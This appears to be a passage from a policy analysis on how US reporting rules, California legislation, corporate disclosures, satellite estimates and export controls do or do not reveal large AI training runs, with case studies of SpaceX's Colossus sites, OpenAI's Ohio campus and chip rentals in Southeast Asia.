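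A company could object that much of this information has little to do with industrial supply. A safety regulator would ask for test results on whether a commercial model helps amateurs make biological weapons, but Congress had not created such a regulator for AI. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like permanent supervision than a study. BIS answered that AI changes quickly enough to require "an ongoing assessment".

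The Act is worded broadly enough to easily cover the duty to report clusters, since the number and location of large clusters are ordinary facts about industrial capacity. Requiring companies to report red-team results is harder to justify on this basis. BIS never put the rule into effect, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

The Act would also have required BIS to keep the reports confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence.

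### After the revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025). This cancelled the instruction to the Commerce Department but did not itself withdraw the proposed rule. Trump told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal since.

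A future president could probably revive the proposal, because BIS also cited the Act itself and a 2012 order that delegates the Act's powers to the Commerce Department, and the 2025 revocation affected neither. But Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so the survey powers would have to be in force at the time.

The Trump administration has since taken a voluntary approach. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to give the government early access to advanced models. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models qualify through a classified test of their cyber capabilities, and the order rules out mandatory approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of licensing. None of the order's three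 main parts, as Linklaters describes them, requires cluster owners to report their clusters.

### California's duty on cluster operators

California came close to enacting a different duty. Its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, in late August, about two weeks before BIS published its proposal. The duty would have applied to anyone who "operates a computing cluster" of at least 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 Gbit/s. Like the BIS proposal, the bill did not require the machines to be in one place.

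The operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Analysts for the California State Assembly described an earlier version as a know-your-customer requirement. The operator would have to identify the customer, its source of payment and its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. It would repeat the checks each time the customer used that much compute, keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also need to be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly. These duties would apply regardless of the customer's nationality, unlike those in the federal customer rule.

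A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill valued the compute at average cloud prices, so a lab could not avoid coverage by showing that its own chips were cheaper to run. With the 69 million chip-hours from the earlier example, any market price above about $1.44 per chip-hour would meet the cost condition. Fines for operators were modest compared with these training costs, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

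Despite its wording, SB 1047's duty on cluster operators would not have covered a lab that used its cluster only for itself, because such a lab has no customer. The bill would have regulated that lab as a developer instead. Before training a covered model, the lab would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

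The bill also required courts to disregard a corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged that structure to avoid liability and it would frustrate enforcement. BIS's proposal had no such provision for the lab with a Norwegian subsidiary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a law on frontier models (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

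### Checking what an owner reports

Egan and Heim had argued for defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their own machines above the threshold. They were concerned with safety within the United States, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer owns the chips. They suggested that large technology companies monitor their internal use and keep records, much as a cloud provider would for a customer. These companies are also among those best able to afford the monitoring.

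The 2024 proposal was tentative about the details and called for more research. It also said that the 2021 order on cloud providers was probably not enough to cover in-house compute, and that the president would need to grant new authority. The proposal favored keeping developers on American clouds, where the government has some oversight, and this is another reason to make owners report. If only rented chips bring scrutiny, a lab that wants to avoid it has a reason to buy its own.

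The main objection is that nobody else can confirm an owner's report. There is no cloud provider's bill to compare it with, and the owner may prefer to report a total below 10^26 operations. Tax offices also rely on self-reporting, but they can check reported wages against figures from employers.

BIS could check some of what an owner reports, such as a cluster's location and capacity, against other companies' records. A large cluster is hard to hide because other companies help to build and run it. The chip seller has invoices, and the electricity company knows the load. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment.

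The size of a training run leaves much less evidence outside the company. BIS could calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a quarter. But if the owner reported no run above 10^26, the report could be true, because the chips might have been serving customers or training several smaller models. The lab with 80,000 chips would be even harder to check. It would not have to report its cluster, so BIS would have to rely on what the lab said about the run and might not know how many chips it had.

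Inspections could help, and the Defense Production Act allows them, but BIS did not propose any. California's auditors would have had access to a developer's unredacted records, but their job was to check its safety duties, not to measure its compute. The whistleblower rewards that Heim and colleagues proposed may work better here than in most industries, because a training run of this size involves many engineers who know roughly how large it is.

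The objection is a good reason to add inspections and protect whistleblowers, but a weak reason to exempt owners from reporting. If owners have no duty to report, a lab can train in secret on its own chips and break no reporting rule. A reporting duty would force that lab to file a false statement or miss a deadline to keep the training secret, and investigators can prove either from the lab's own logs.

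## SpaceX's own chips and OpenAI's leased campus

Neither of the 2024 federal proposals took effect, so neither requires an American lab to report what it trains on its own machines. A lab with a large site still has to deal with air-quality agencies, shareholders, lenders and sometimes a landlord, who each learn something about the site. SpaceX and OpenAI both have sites that don't depend on an ordinary cloud contract. SpaceX runs its own data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI has leased a campus in Ohio that another company is building.

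### Who owns the chips at Colossus

SpaceX, the rocket company, became an AI developer on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Elon Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the business disclosure it had to make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, covers two AI sites: Colossus in Memphis, and Colossus II, which has buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. In June 2026, the two sites had about 1.0 gigawatt (GW) of power for computing, roughly five times the estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site six months earlier.

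The most detailed chip counts come from the trade press. According to Hardwareluxx's *Leasing-Vereinbarung für 40 Milliarden US-Dollar an KI-Hardware* (2026), Colossus has 230,000 Nvidia chips, most of them H100s, and Colossus II has 550,000 newer GB200s and GB300s. SpaceX planned to add 660,000 more between October and December. That would bring the total to 1.44 million, the same figure as in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (2026).

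SpaceX doesn't own all of these chips. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reported that xAI leased chips and other equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, and that SpaceX recorded the deal as $4.5 billion of debt. Valor's chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

In October 2026, SpaceX arranged a much larger lease of the same kind. An affiliate of Apollo Global Management, another investment firm, will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for total principal payments of about $40 billion, as Sriram reported in *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo* adds that the equipment will arrive in batches from the first half of 2027, and that each batch will have its own lease of five to five and a quarter years. Musk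 announced that the financing had "closed", but SpaceX told the SEC it had a binding commitment, which it aimed to complete by the end of the year.

The contract is a "master finance lease", according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. Musk called the deal debt. In a finance lease, the lessee uses the equipment for most of its working life and bears most of the risk of owning it. Accountants therefore treat the lease much like a loan, and the chips appear on the lessee's balance sheet even though the lessor holds legal title.

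SpaceX will therefore run hundreds of thousands of chips that belong to someone else. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier version of the financing proposal that would have paid for roughly 360,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. The lessor is unlikely to act as a check on the training. It needs to know that the equipment exists, is insured and will hold its value, but it has little reason to care what SpaceX trains as long as the payments arrive. Both SpaceX and the lessor might have had to report under the duty that BIS proposed for cluster owners in 2024.

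### Renting to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX also rents chips to competing developers. In May 2026, it signed contracts with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic gets full access to Colossus and will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google will get about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with processors and memory, under what Verdict describes as a cloud services agreement.

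These rentals now make up much of SpaceX's AI business. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX raised US$40 billion in debt deal, predicts neocloud shakeout* puts SpaceX's AI revenue at $7.56 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Three months of Anthropic's full fee come to $3.75 billion, about half of that.

These contracts would have made SpaceX an infrastructure provider under the January 2024 customer-identification proposal. But Anthropic and Google are American companies, so SpaceX would not have had to report their training. And when SpaceX trained Grok, it would have had no customer to identify.

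If Congress extended the rule to American customers, SpaceX would have to report Anthropic's large training runs to the government but not its own. It would also collect detailed usage data on a direct competitor. Heim and colleagues raised both problems in 2024 for providers that also develop AI, but had in mind established cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google. SpaceX started as a developer that built machines for itself. It says in its registration statement that it will sell "excess capacity" to a limited number of third parties.

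SpaceX can also take that capacity back for Grok. Its contracts with Anthropic and Google let it cancel with 90 days' notice and reclaim its machines if it suddenly needs more of them for Grok, Fortune (2026) reports. One attraction of the schemes described earlier was that a cloud provider can cut off a customer. SpaceX could use that power against a rival for commercial reasons, then use the same chips for a training run that no provider-based rule covers.

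Google is a large cloud provider, so it could use the 110,000 chips in its SpaceX contract for its own models or rent them to its own customers. If Google rented them out, SpaceX would know only that Google was the customer, and Google would have to identify whoever was training on them.

Other developers may follow. Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune. Musk has predicted that most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips, will fail or merge because lenders no longer want to finance them. Neoclouds compete with SpaceX, so he has an interest in saying this, and IBTimes UK notes that CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the largest, pointed to differences in their business models and funding. But if he is even partly right, labs will rent a larger share of their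 chips from companies that also train models.

### What SpaceX has to disclose

SpaceX's registration statement lists many permits it needs to build and run a data center, including zoning and building permits, stormwater and wastewater permits, fire-safety approvals, and air-quality permits for permanent diesel generators and gas turbines. The air permits are the most useful for estimating a site's size. Colossus II can run entirely on a gas power plant that SpaceX built next to it, so the local electricity company may never see most of the load. An air-quality agency still needs to know which turbines SpaceX installs and how much they may emit. An outsider can use the turbines' rated output to calculate the most power the site can generate for itself.

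A permit doesn't reveal how the company uses the electricity. An air-quality agency is concerned with a turbine's emissions, whether the turbine powers a training run, a chatbot or a steel mill. Permits also follow a different schedule from training, because a company applies for one before it installs the turbines and then trains many models under it.

Securities law produces more information about AI. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks, and is liable to investors for false or misleading statements. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts. In these respects a securities filing is better evidence than an unaudited report from a lab to a regulator. SpaceX must also promptly report major agreements outside its ordinary business, and it disclosed the Apollo commitment two days after signing it.

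SpaceX says in its registration statement that it designed the next phase of expansion at Colossus II to train Grok-5, its next model. It also says it expects its future models to scale toward several trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Investors can learn from this roughly where SpaceX intends to train Grok-5 and why it is spending the money. But SpaceX gives no start date, FLOP count or safety test results in the statement, and it describes a plan to train the model without reporting that training has begun.

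SpaceX's accounts also give some indication of how it uses its chips. The company writes off their cost over several years and charges this depreciation to different lines depending on their use. In the first quarter of 2026, chip depreciation within its AI research and development costs was $908 million higher than a year earlier. The cost of revenue for the whole AI business, which includes the cost of serving paying users, rose by only $5 million. SpaceX was apparently using most of its new chips for research, which includes training. If it treats rented chips as a cost of revenue, later accounts should show a shift towards that line as Anthropic and Google start using them. The accounts give little more detail about training than this, and the research figure combines three months of experiments, failed runs and finished models.

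SpaceX can also leave out anything the law doesn't require. An early draft of the registration statement gave the construction cost of the first two Colossus II clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In the public version, SpaceX says only that the cost was considerably lower than industry benchmarks. Journalists got the figure because someone let them see the draft.

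Even a public filing can leave a contract's length and scope unclear. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, compares the registration statement, which lists monthly fees from Anthropic through May 2029, with Musk's description of the contract as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Neither company filed a clarification. Accounts of what Anthropic is renting also differ. Bavto (2026) says it has exclusive use of Colossus, but a reader in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1* quotes a sentence from the original filing in which SpaceX says that the agreements cover capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II".

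The same reader concluded that Anthropic was paying to "serve Claude", meaning to run finished models for users. That may be right, but the quoted sentence mentions only "access to compute capacity". If Anthropic used 220,000 chips with the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days. Investors can therefore see that a customer has enough computing power for a very large training run, but not whether it is doing one.

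The rental contracts would produce the most useful records. SpaceX has to know which chips each customer has and for how long, and if it manages the machines, it can probably measure how heavily they are used. SpaceX has a commercial reason to keep this information because of the contracts, but they don't require it to give the information to a regulator. For Grok, the equivalent records are SpaceX's own logs.

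### The campus in Ohio

At OpenAI's campus, different companies fill the roles that SpaceX combines. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The landlord, SB Energy, is a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and develops data centers and energy projects. It is leading the construction and will own and operate the finished campus. It also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should come online in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

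Nvidia, which makes the chips, also guarantees the first 4.25 GW of the site's capacity. If OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion. Deutscher relays these details from the *Wall Street Journal*, which cites unnamed sources. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

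No one has announced who will own the chips. In July, while Nvidia and OpenAI were still negotiating, the press reported a possible $250 billion loan for the lease and some of the construction. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) notes that this sum did not include chips, which could more than double the cost. Nvidia was reportedly considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases for OpenAI. OpenAI could end up owning the chips, owing money on them, or leasing them as SpaceX does.

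| | Colossus and Colossus II | Ohio campus |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | SpaceX | SB Energy |
| Power | SpaceX's own gas plants and batteries, plus the grid | SB Energy's planned power plant and lines |
| Title to the chips | SpaceX in part; Valor for some leased equipment; Apollo's affiliate for the 2027 deliveries | Not announced |
| Operator of the chips | SpaceX | Probably OpenAI |
| Trainer | SpaceX; perhaps Anthropic and Google on rented chips | OpenAI |
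| Outside financial backing | Chip lessors and other lenders | Nvidia's guarantees, SB Energy's lenders |

### Whether the landlord is a cloud provider

SB Energy will own a campus whose tenant trains some of the world's most powerful models. Under the 2024 proposal, SB Energy would be an infrastructure provider only if it offered "processing, storage, networks" or similar computing resources on which the customer could run software, so supplying electricity, cooling and floor space would not be enough.

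Counting power and cooling as similar resources because chips need them goes too far, since it would make every electricity company that supplies a data center a cloud provider. Commerce also seems to have rejected that reading. In its example of a model trained in another company's building, the building's owner has nothing to report.

SB Energy will operate the campus, and whether that makes it a landlord or a provider depends on what "operate" means. If it means keeping the turbines, pumps and buildings running, SB Energy remains a landlord, even if its staff also replace broken servers on OpenAI's instructions. But if SB Energy bought the chips, kept them running and charged OpenAI for access, the arrangement would be a bare-metal rental and SB Energy would be a provider. In a long lease with one tenant, the companies could switch from one arrangement to the other by amending a contract,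 without any visible change at the site.

It is less clear whether a company that only finances chips counts as a cloud provider. Apollo's affiliate will supply SpaceX with physical machines, and the 2024 definition covers products as well as services and includes bare-metal servers. However, BIS took that definition from Order 13984, which adds that the customer typically does not control most of the underlying hardware, whereas SpaceX will control all of it. The affiliate is therefore probably an equipment lessor rather than a cloud provider, and the same would apply to Nvidia if it leased chips to OpenAI.

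Even if SB Energy were classified as a provider, it would have had no training to report under the 2024 proposal, because OpenAI is an American company. A rule requiring landlords to report domestic training would need wider definitions of both "provider" and "customer".

### What the landlord and the chip seller can see

SB Energy will still know when each building opens, and because it is also building the power plant, it should be able to measure OpenAI's hourly electricity use. Most of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system provides a second measurement. A load that stays high and steady for weeks would suggest training, but serving customers in several time zones can also produce a steady load, and OpenAI could do both at once.

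SB Energy wouldn't know which model OpenAI was training, or whether OpenAI was training one large model or ten small ones. It probably wouldn't know the number or type of chips either, unless it helped install them. If the chips were made by Nvidia, Nvidia would know both, because it would have sold them.

A regulator could estimate the FLOP in a training run in Ohio by getting the number of chips and their peak speed from Nvidia, and a rough idea of utilisation and time in use from SB Energy's power readings. The estimate would be about as good as one from a cloud provider's bill. But nobody is legally required to combine these records, and both companies have reasons to keep a customer's information confidential.

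Neither company is fully independent of OpenAI. Nvidia stands to lose up to $105 billion if the project fails, and it profits if OpenAI buys more of its chips. Nvidia and OpenAI also both hold shares in SB Energy, in which OpenAI invested $500 million before it signed the lease. These shareholdings are probably too small to give control of SB Energy. At the $50 billion valuation that SB Energy has reportedly sought for a stock market listing, Nvidia's $1.5 billion would buy about 3%. The guarantees matter more because they give Nvidia a much larger financial interest in keeping OpenAI as the tenant.

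The duties that apply in Ohio resemble those in Memphis, but more companies share them. SB Energy will need permits for the buildings and power lines, and an air permit if the power plant burns gas. OpenAI was still a private company when it signed the lease, so it did not have to publish accounts like SpaceX's. Investors can learn about the project through Nvidia, because US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose the most it might have to pay under a significant guarantee. If SB Energy goes public, it will have to describe its main tenant and the lease's main terms. SB Energy could do all of this accurately without knowing that a particular training run had taken place.

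Contract terms could go further than any of these laws. Nvidia is taking on enough risk that it could demand regular information about the campus, and SB Energy could ask for notice before OpenAI makes large changes in its power use. Lenders commonly impose such conditions, but to protect their money. Nothing in the reported terms gives Nvidia or SB Energy a say in what OpenAI trains.

### Counting data centers from above

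Outsiders have learned a lot about these sites without any reporting requirement. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a database, *Frontier Data Centers*, compiled from satellite images, permits and company announcements. A large AI data center has to get rid of a great deal of heat, and its cooling units stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Epoch's researchers count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that, how much power the computers can draw. They compare the result with permits and company statements where these exist, and then estimate how many chips the site could hold.

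OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would suit this method well, because anyone with a recent satellite image could count its cooling fans. According to Deutscher, the campus will use a closed cooling loop in which pumps carry warm water outside and fans blow air over the pipes.

When Epoch launched the database in November 2025, it covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, so the database is most complete for the clusters that could train a leading model. Smaller sites, and those inside ordinary commercial data centers with many tenants, are much harder to find and measure.

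The estimates can also be wrong because cooling units of the same size vary in capacity and operators install spare ones. An image may show cooling units at a building that doesn't have its chips yet. Some companies also build so fast that images soon go out of date. SpaceX brought the first cluster at Colossus II online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center.

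Independent figures help catch such errors. For Colossus, Tom's Hardware reports more than 220,000 chips and over 300 megawatts, or about 1.36 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. This is plausible for a site with mostly H100s, which would draw about half of that power. At the same ratio, the 780,000 chips that Hardwareluxx lists for both sites would draw 1.06 gigawatts, close to the 1.0 gigawatts that SpaceX gave in June. The match is partly luck, because the newer chips at Colossus II draw more power than H100s and the two figures date from different months. Still, even this rough check would have made it easy to reject a claim of three million chips at these sites.

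### From gigawatts to training runs

Power capacity sets a limit on training because every operation takes energy. The earlier example of a run with 10^26 operations took about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. At 1.36 kilowatts per chip, that is:

69 million chip-hours × 1.36 kilowatts ≈ 94 million kilowatt-hours, or 94 gigawatt-hours

A 1 GW site can supply that much energy in about four days. In 90 days it can supply 2,160 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 23 such runs. An inspector who knew only that a site had 1 GW of capacity and H100-class chips could rule out more than about 2.3 × 10^27 training operations there in a quarter.

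That limit helps a regulator decide where to look. A 5-megawatt building would need more than two years to complete the same run, so the regulator could ignore it. Training a leading model at the scale of 2026 would require a site, or a group of connected sites, big enough to attract attention.

The limit changes with each generation of chips, because newer ones perform more operations for the same energy. The Ohio campus will open with hardware that is not yet on sale. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia expects its Rubin Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2027, to deliver 15 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with up to 3.5 for current systems. The new rack will also use more power, so performance per watt will rise less than performance per rack. An analyst who applied the H100 ratio to Ohio would still badly underestimate the site's computing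 capacity.

Power readings can show that the machines are busy, but not what they are doing. If the 1 GW site ran at full load for all 90 days, its owner could have trained one model with 2.3 × 10^27 operations, 23 models with 10^26 each, or 25 models that each stayed just below that threshold. It could also have trained nothing and spent the quarter answering users' questions, or rented every chip to another lab. The fuel bill, the required air permit and the view of the fans from above would be the same in every case.

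## Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia

The US government can learn something about a data center in Tennessee or Ohio from air permits, securities filings and a landlord's meters. It has little of this information when the chips are in Malaysia or Singapore. It can still control the sale of the chips, because US export law applies to American technology abroad.

BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting the chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which in May described such rentals as lawful. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for most large rentals of this kind.

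Until then, export law covered Chinese companies that bought chips but mostly missed those that rented them, the opposite of the gap in the customer-identification rule proposed in 2024.

### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

The EAR apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item or what it is used for within a single foreign country.

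Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H100s. Delivering them to Malaysia is an export or a reexport, so BIS can require a licence. A Chinese company then rents the chips over the internet. It uploads its code and training data, runs the job and downloads the finished model. The chips stay where they are, the Malaysian company still owns them, and the Chinese company receives only the results of its own calculations.

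In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Washington research institute IAPS, lists another such opinion from 2011. BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

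A data center in Malaysia or Singapore could therefore generally sell computing time to a customer that could not buy the chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described the law this way in July 2026, with two qualifications. Giving a foreign customer access to controlled technology over a network can be an export even if providing computing time is not. Americans who support certain activities abroad may also need a licence for their own work.

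National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those imports served local customers and American cloud companies, so import totals alone don't measure Chinese demand.

### The rule on where the buyer's parent is based

BIS closed one route with a rule released in October 2023. Since that November, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

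A seller would need a licence to supply 1,000 H100s to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. Before November 2026, the seller would not have needed one to supply the same chips to an independent Singaporean company. That company could then have rented all 1,000 to Alibaba, and on the usual reading of the advisory opinions, this would not have counted as an export to Alibaba.

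On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance restating the headquarters rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters had become unsure about the rule after BIS stopped enforcing later rules that had moved part of it to another section of the EAR. The guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, as long as they otherwise followed the EAR. It does not appear to have addressed rentals as such, and Freshfields saw no general ban on them two months later.

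### Military uses, warning signs and conditions on licences

Some rentals were risky even under the old reading. In May 2025, BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in embargoed countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for such a use. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as in the customer-identification proposal. Renting chips to a Chinese retailer for a shopping assistant was probably safe, but a data center that rented them to a military contractor might have put itself and its chip supplier in breach.

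BIS also published a list of warning signs, including a customer that rents out computing power and can't confirm that its own users are based outside China. BIS told sellers to look more closely at data centers with over 10 megawatts of power for advanced chips, enough to run about 7,000 H100s at the power use per chip reported for Colossus. A warning sign doesn't forbid the sale, but the seller has to investigate first.

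Export control duties can extend to companies that never export anything. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing, storing, using or servicing an item if they know it was exported illegally. A bank that lends against smuggled chips or a data center that runs them could therefore break the law. BIS has also enforced the broad meaning of knowledge, which includes having "reason to know". According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the chip-design software company Cadence paid $140 million in 2025 in a case where BIS said the company had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university.

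BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026, it began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Chinese recipients must, among other conditions, screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, another large technology company. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the main model concerned.

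This had the odd result that a data center in China would have had to check its remote users to get its chips, while an independent data center in Malaysia had no such general duty.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to address offshore computing in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, China and other embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal, and all other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, fell in between.

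Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

This rating is the same in 8-bit arithmetic because the higher speed and the smaller number of bits cancel out, unlike in the cluster threshold that BIS proposed in 2024.

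The cap came to about 50,000 H100s per country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that a country could raise its cap by up to 100% by aligning its controls with US controls, and that cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centers outside the cap.

The rule also controlled model weights, and this part would have mattered more for oversight of training. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained above a compute threshold, including weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export law. A lab that trained such a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips could have needed a US licence to send the weights to a third country. Companies based in allied countries were exempt if they stored the weights securely.

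Cloud providers would have had to watch for such models. BIS listed it as a warning sign if a provider helped train a covered model for a company based outside the allied countries, because the customer might take the weights home. Chip buyers using the exception for allied countries had to promise not to rent out the chips for such training without permission. Unlike most US export controls on chips, these provisions depended partly on what the customer was training.

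BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the control on model weights.

Commerce can still restrict a particular model by letter. IAPS describes a letter in which Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on military intelligence controls, and IAPS found it unclear whether those controls cover someone who only uses a model over a network.

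### The licence rule of November 2026

The rule that replaced it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country.

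That threshold is low. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed it. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS therefore wants to decide on nearly every rental big enough to be useful for AI development, rather than single out frontier training runs. It will consider applications case by case.

The supplier has to find out who the data center's customers are and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. In effect, BIS enforces a know-your-customer duty on foreign data centers through their chip supply. This rule can reach an independent foreign provider that uses chips subject to the EAR, which the 2024 customer-identification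 proposal could not.

The licence requirement continues after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Malaysia starts with local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for companies in embargoed countries (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so renting through a go-between doesn't remove the requirement.

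BIS sees a high risk that advanced chips will be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it added a separate licence requirement for chips going to those countries, whoever the end customer is. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they report to BIS monthly.

The table shows how the law treats five transactions, each involving 1,000 H100s (about 15.8 million TPP) and none with a military purpose.

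| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | Licence required | Licence required |
| An independent Malaysian company buys them for local customers | No licence in practice | Licence required |
| That company rents them all to a Chinese company | Generally treated as lawful; BIS now disputes this | Licence required |
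| An American lab installs them in its own Malaysian data center | No licence in practice | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A Chinese company rents them in Virginia | Not an export | Outside the rule |

The Virginia case requires no export license because the chips stay in the United States. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have required the American provider to identify this customer, but it never took effect. A Chinese company may therefore face fewer legal obstacles to renting advanced chips in the United States than in Malaysia, unless the company is on a blacklist or the rental supports a prohibited use.

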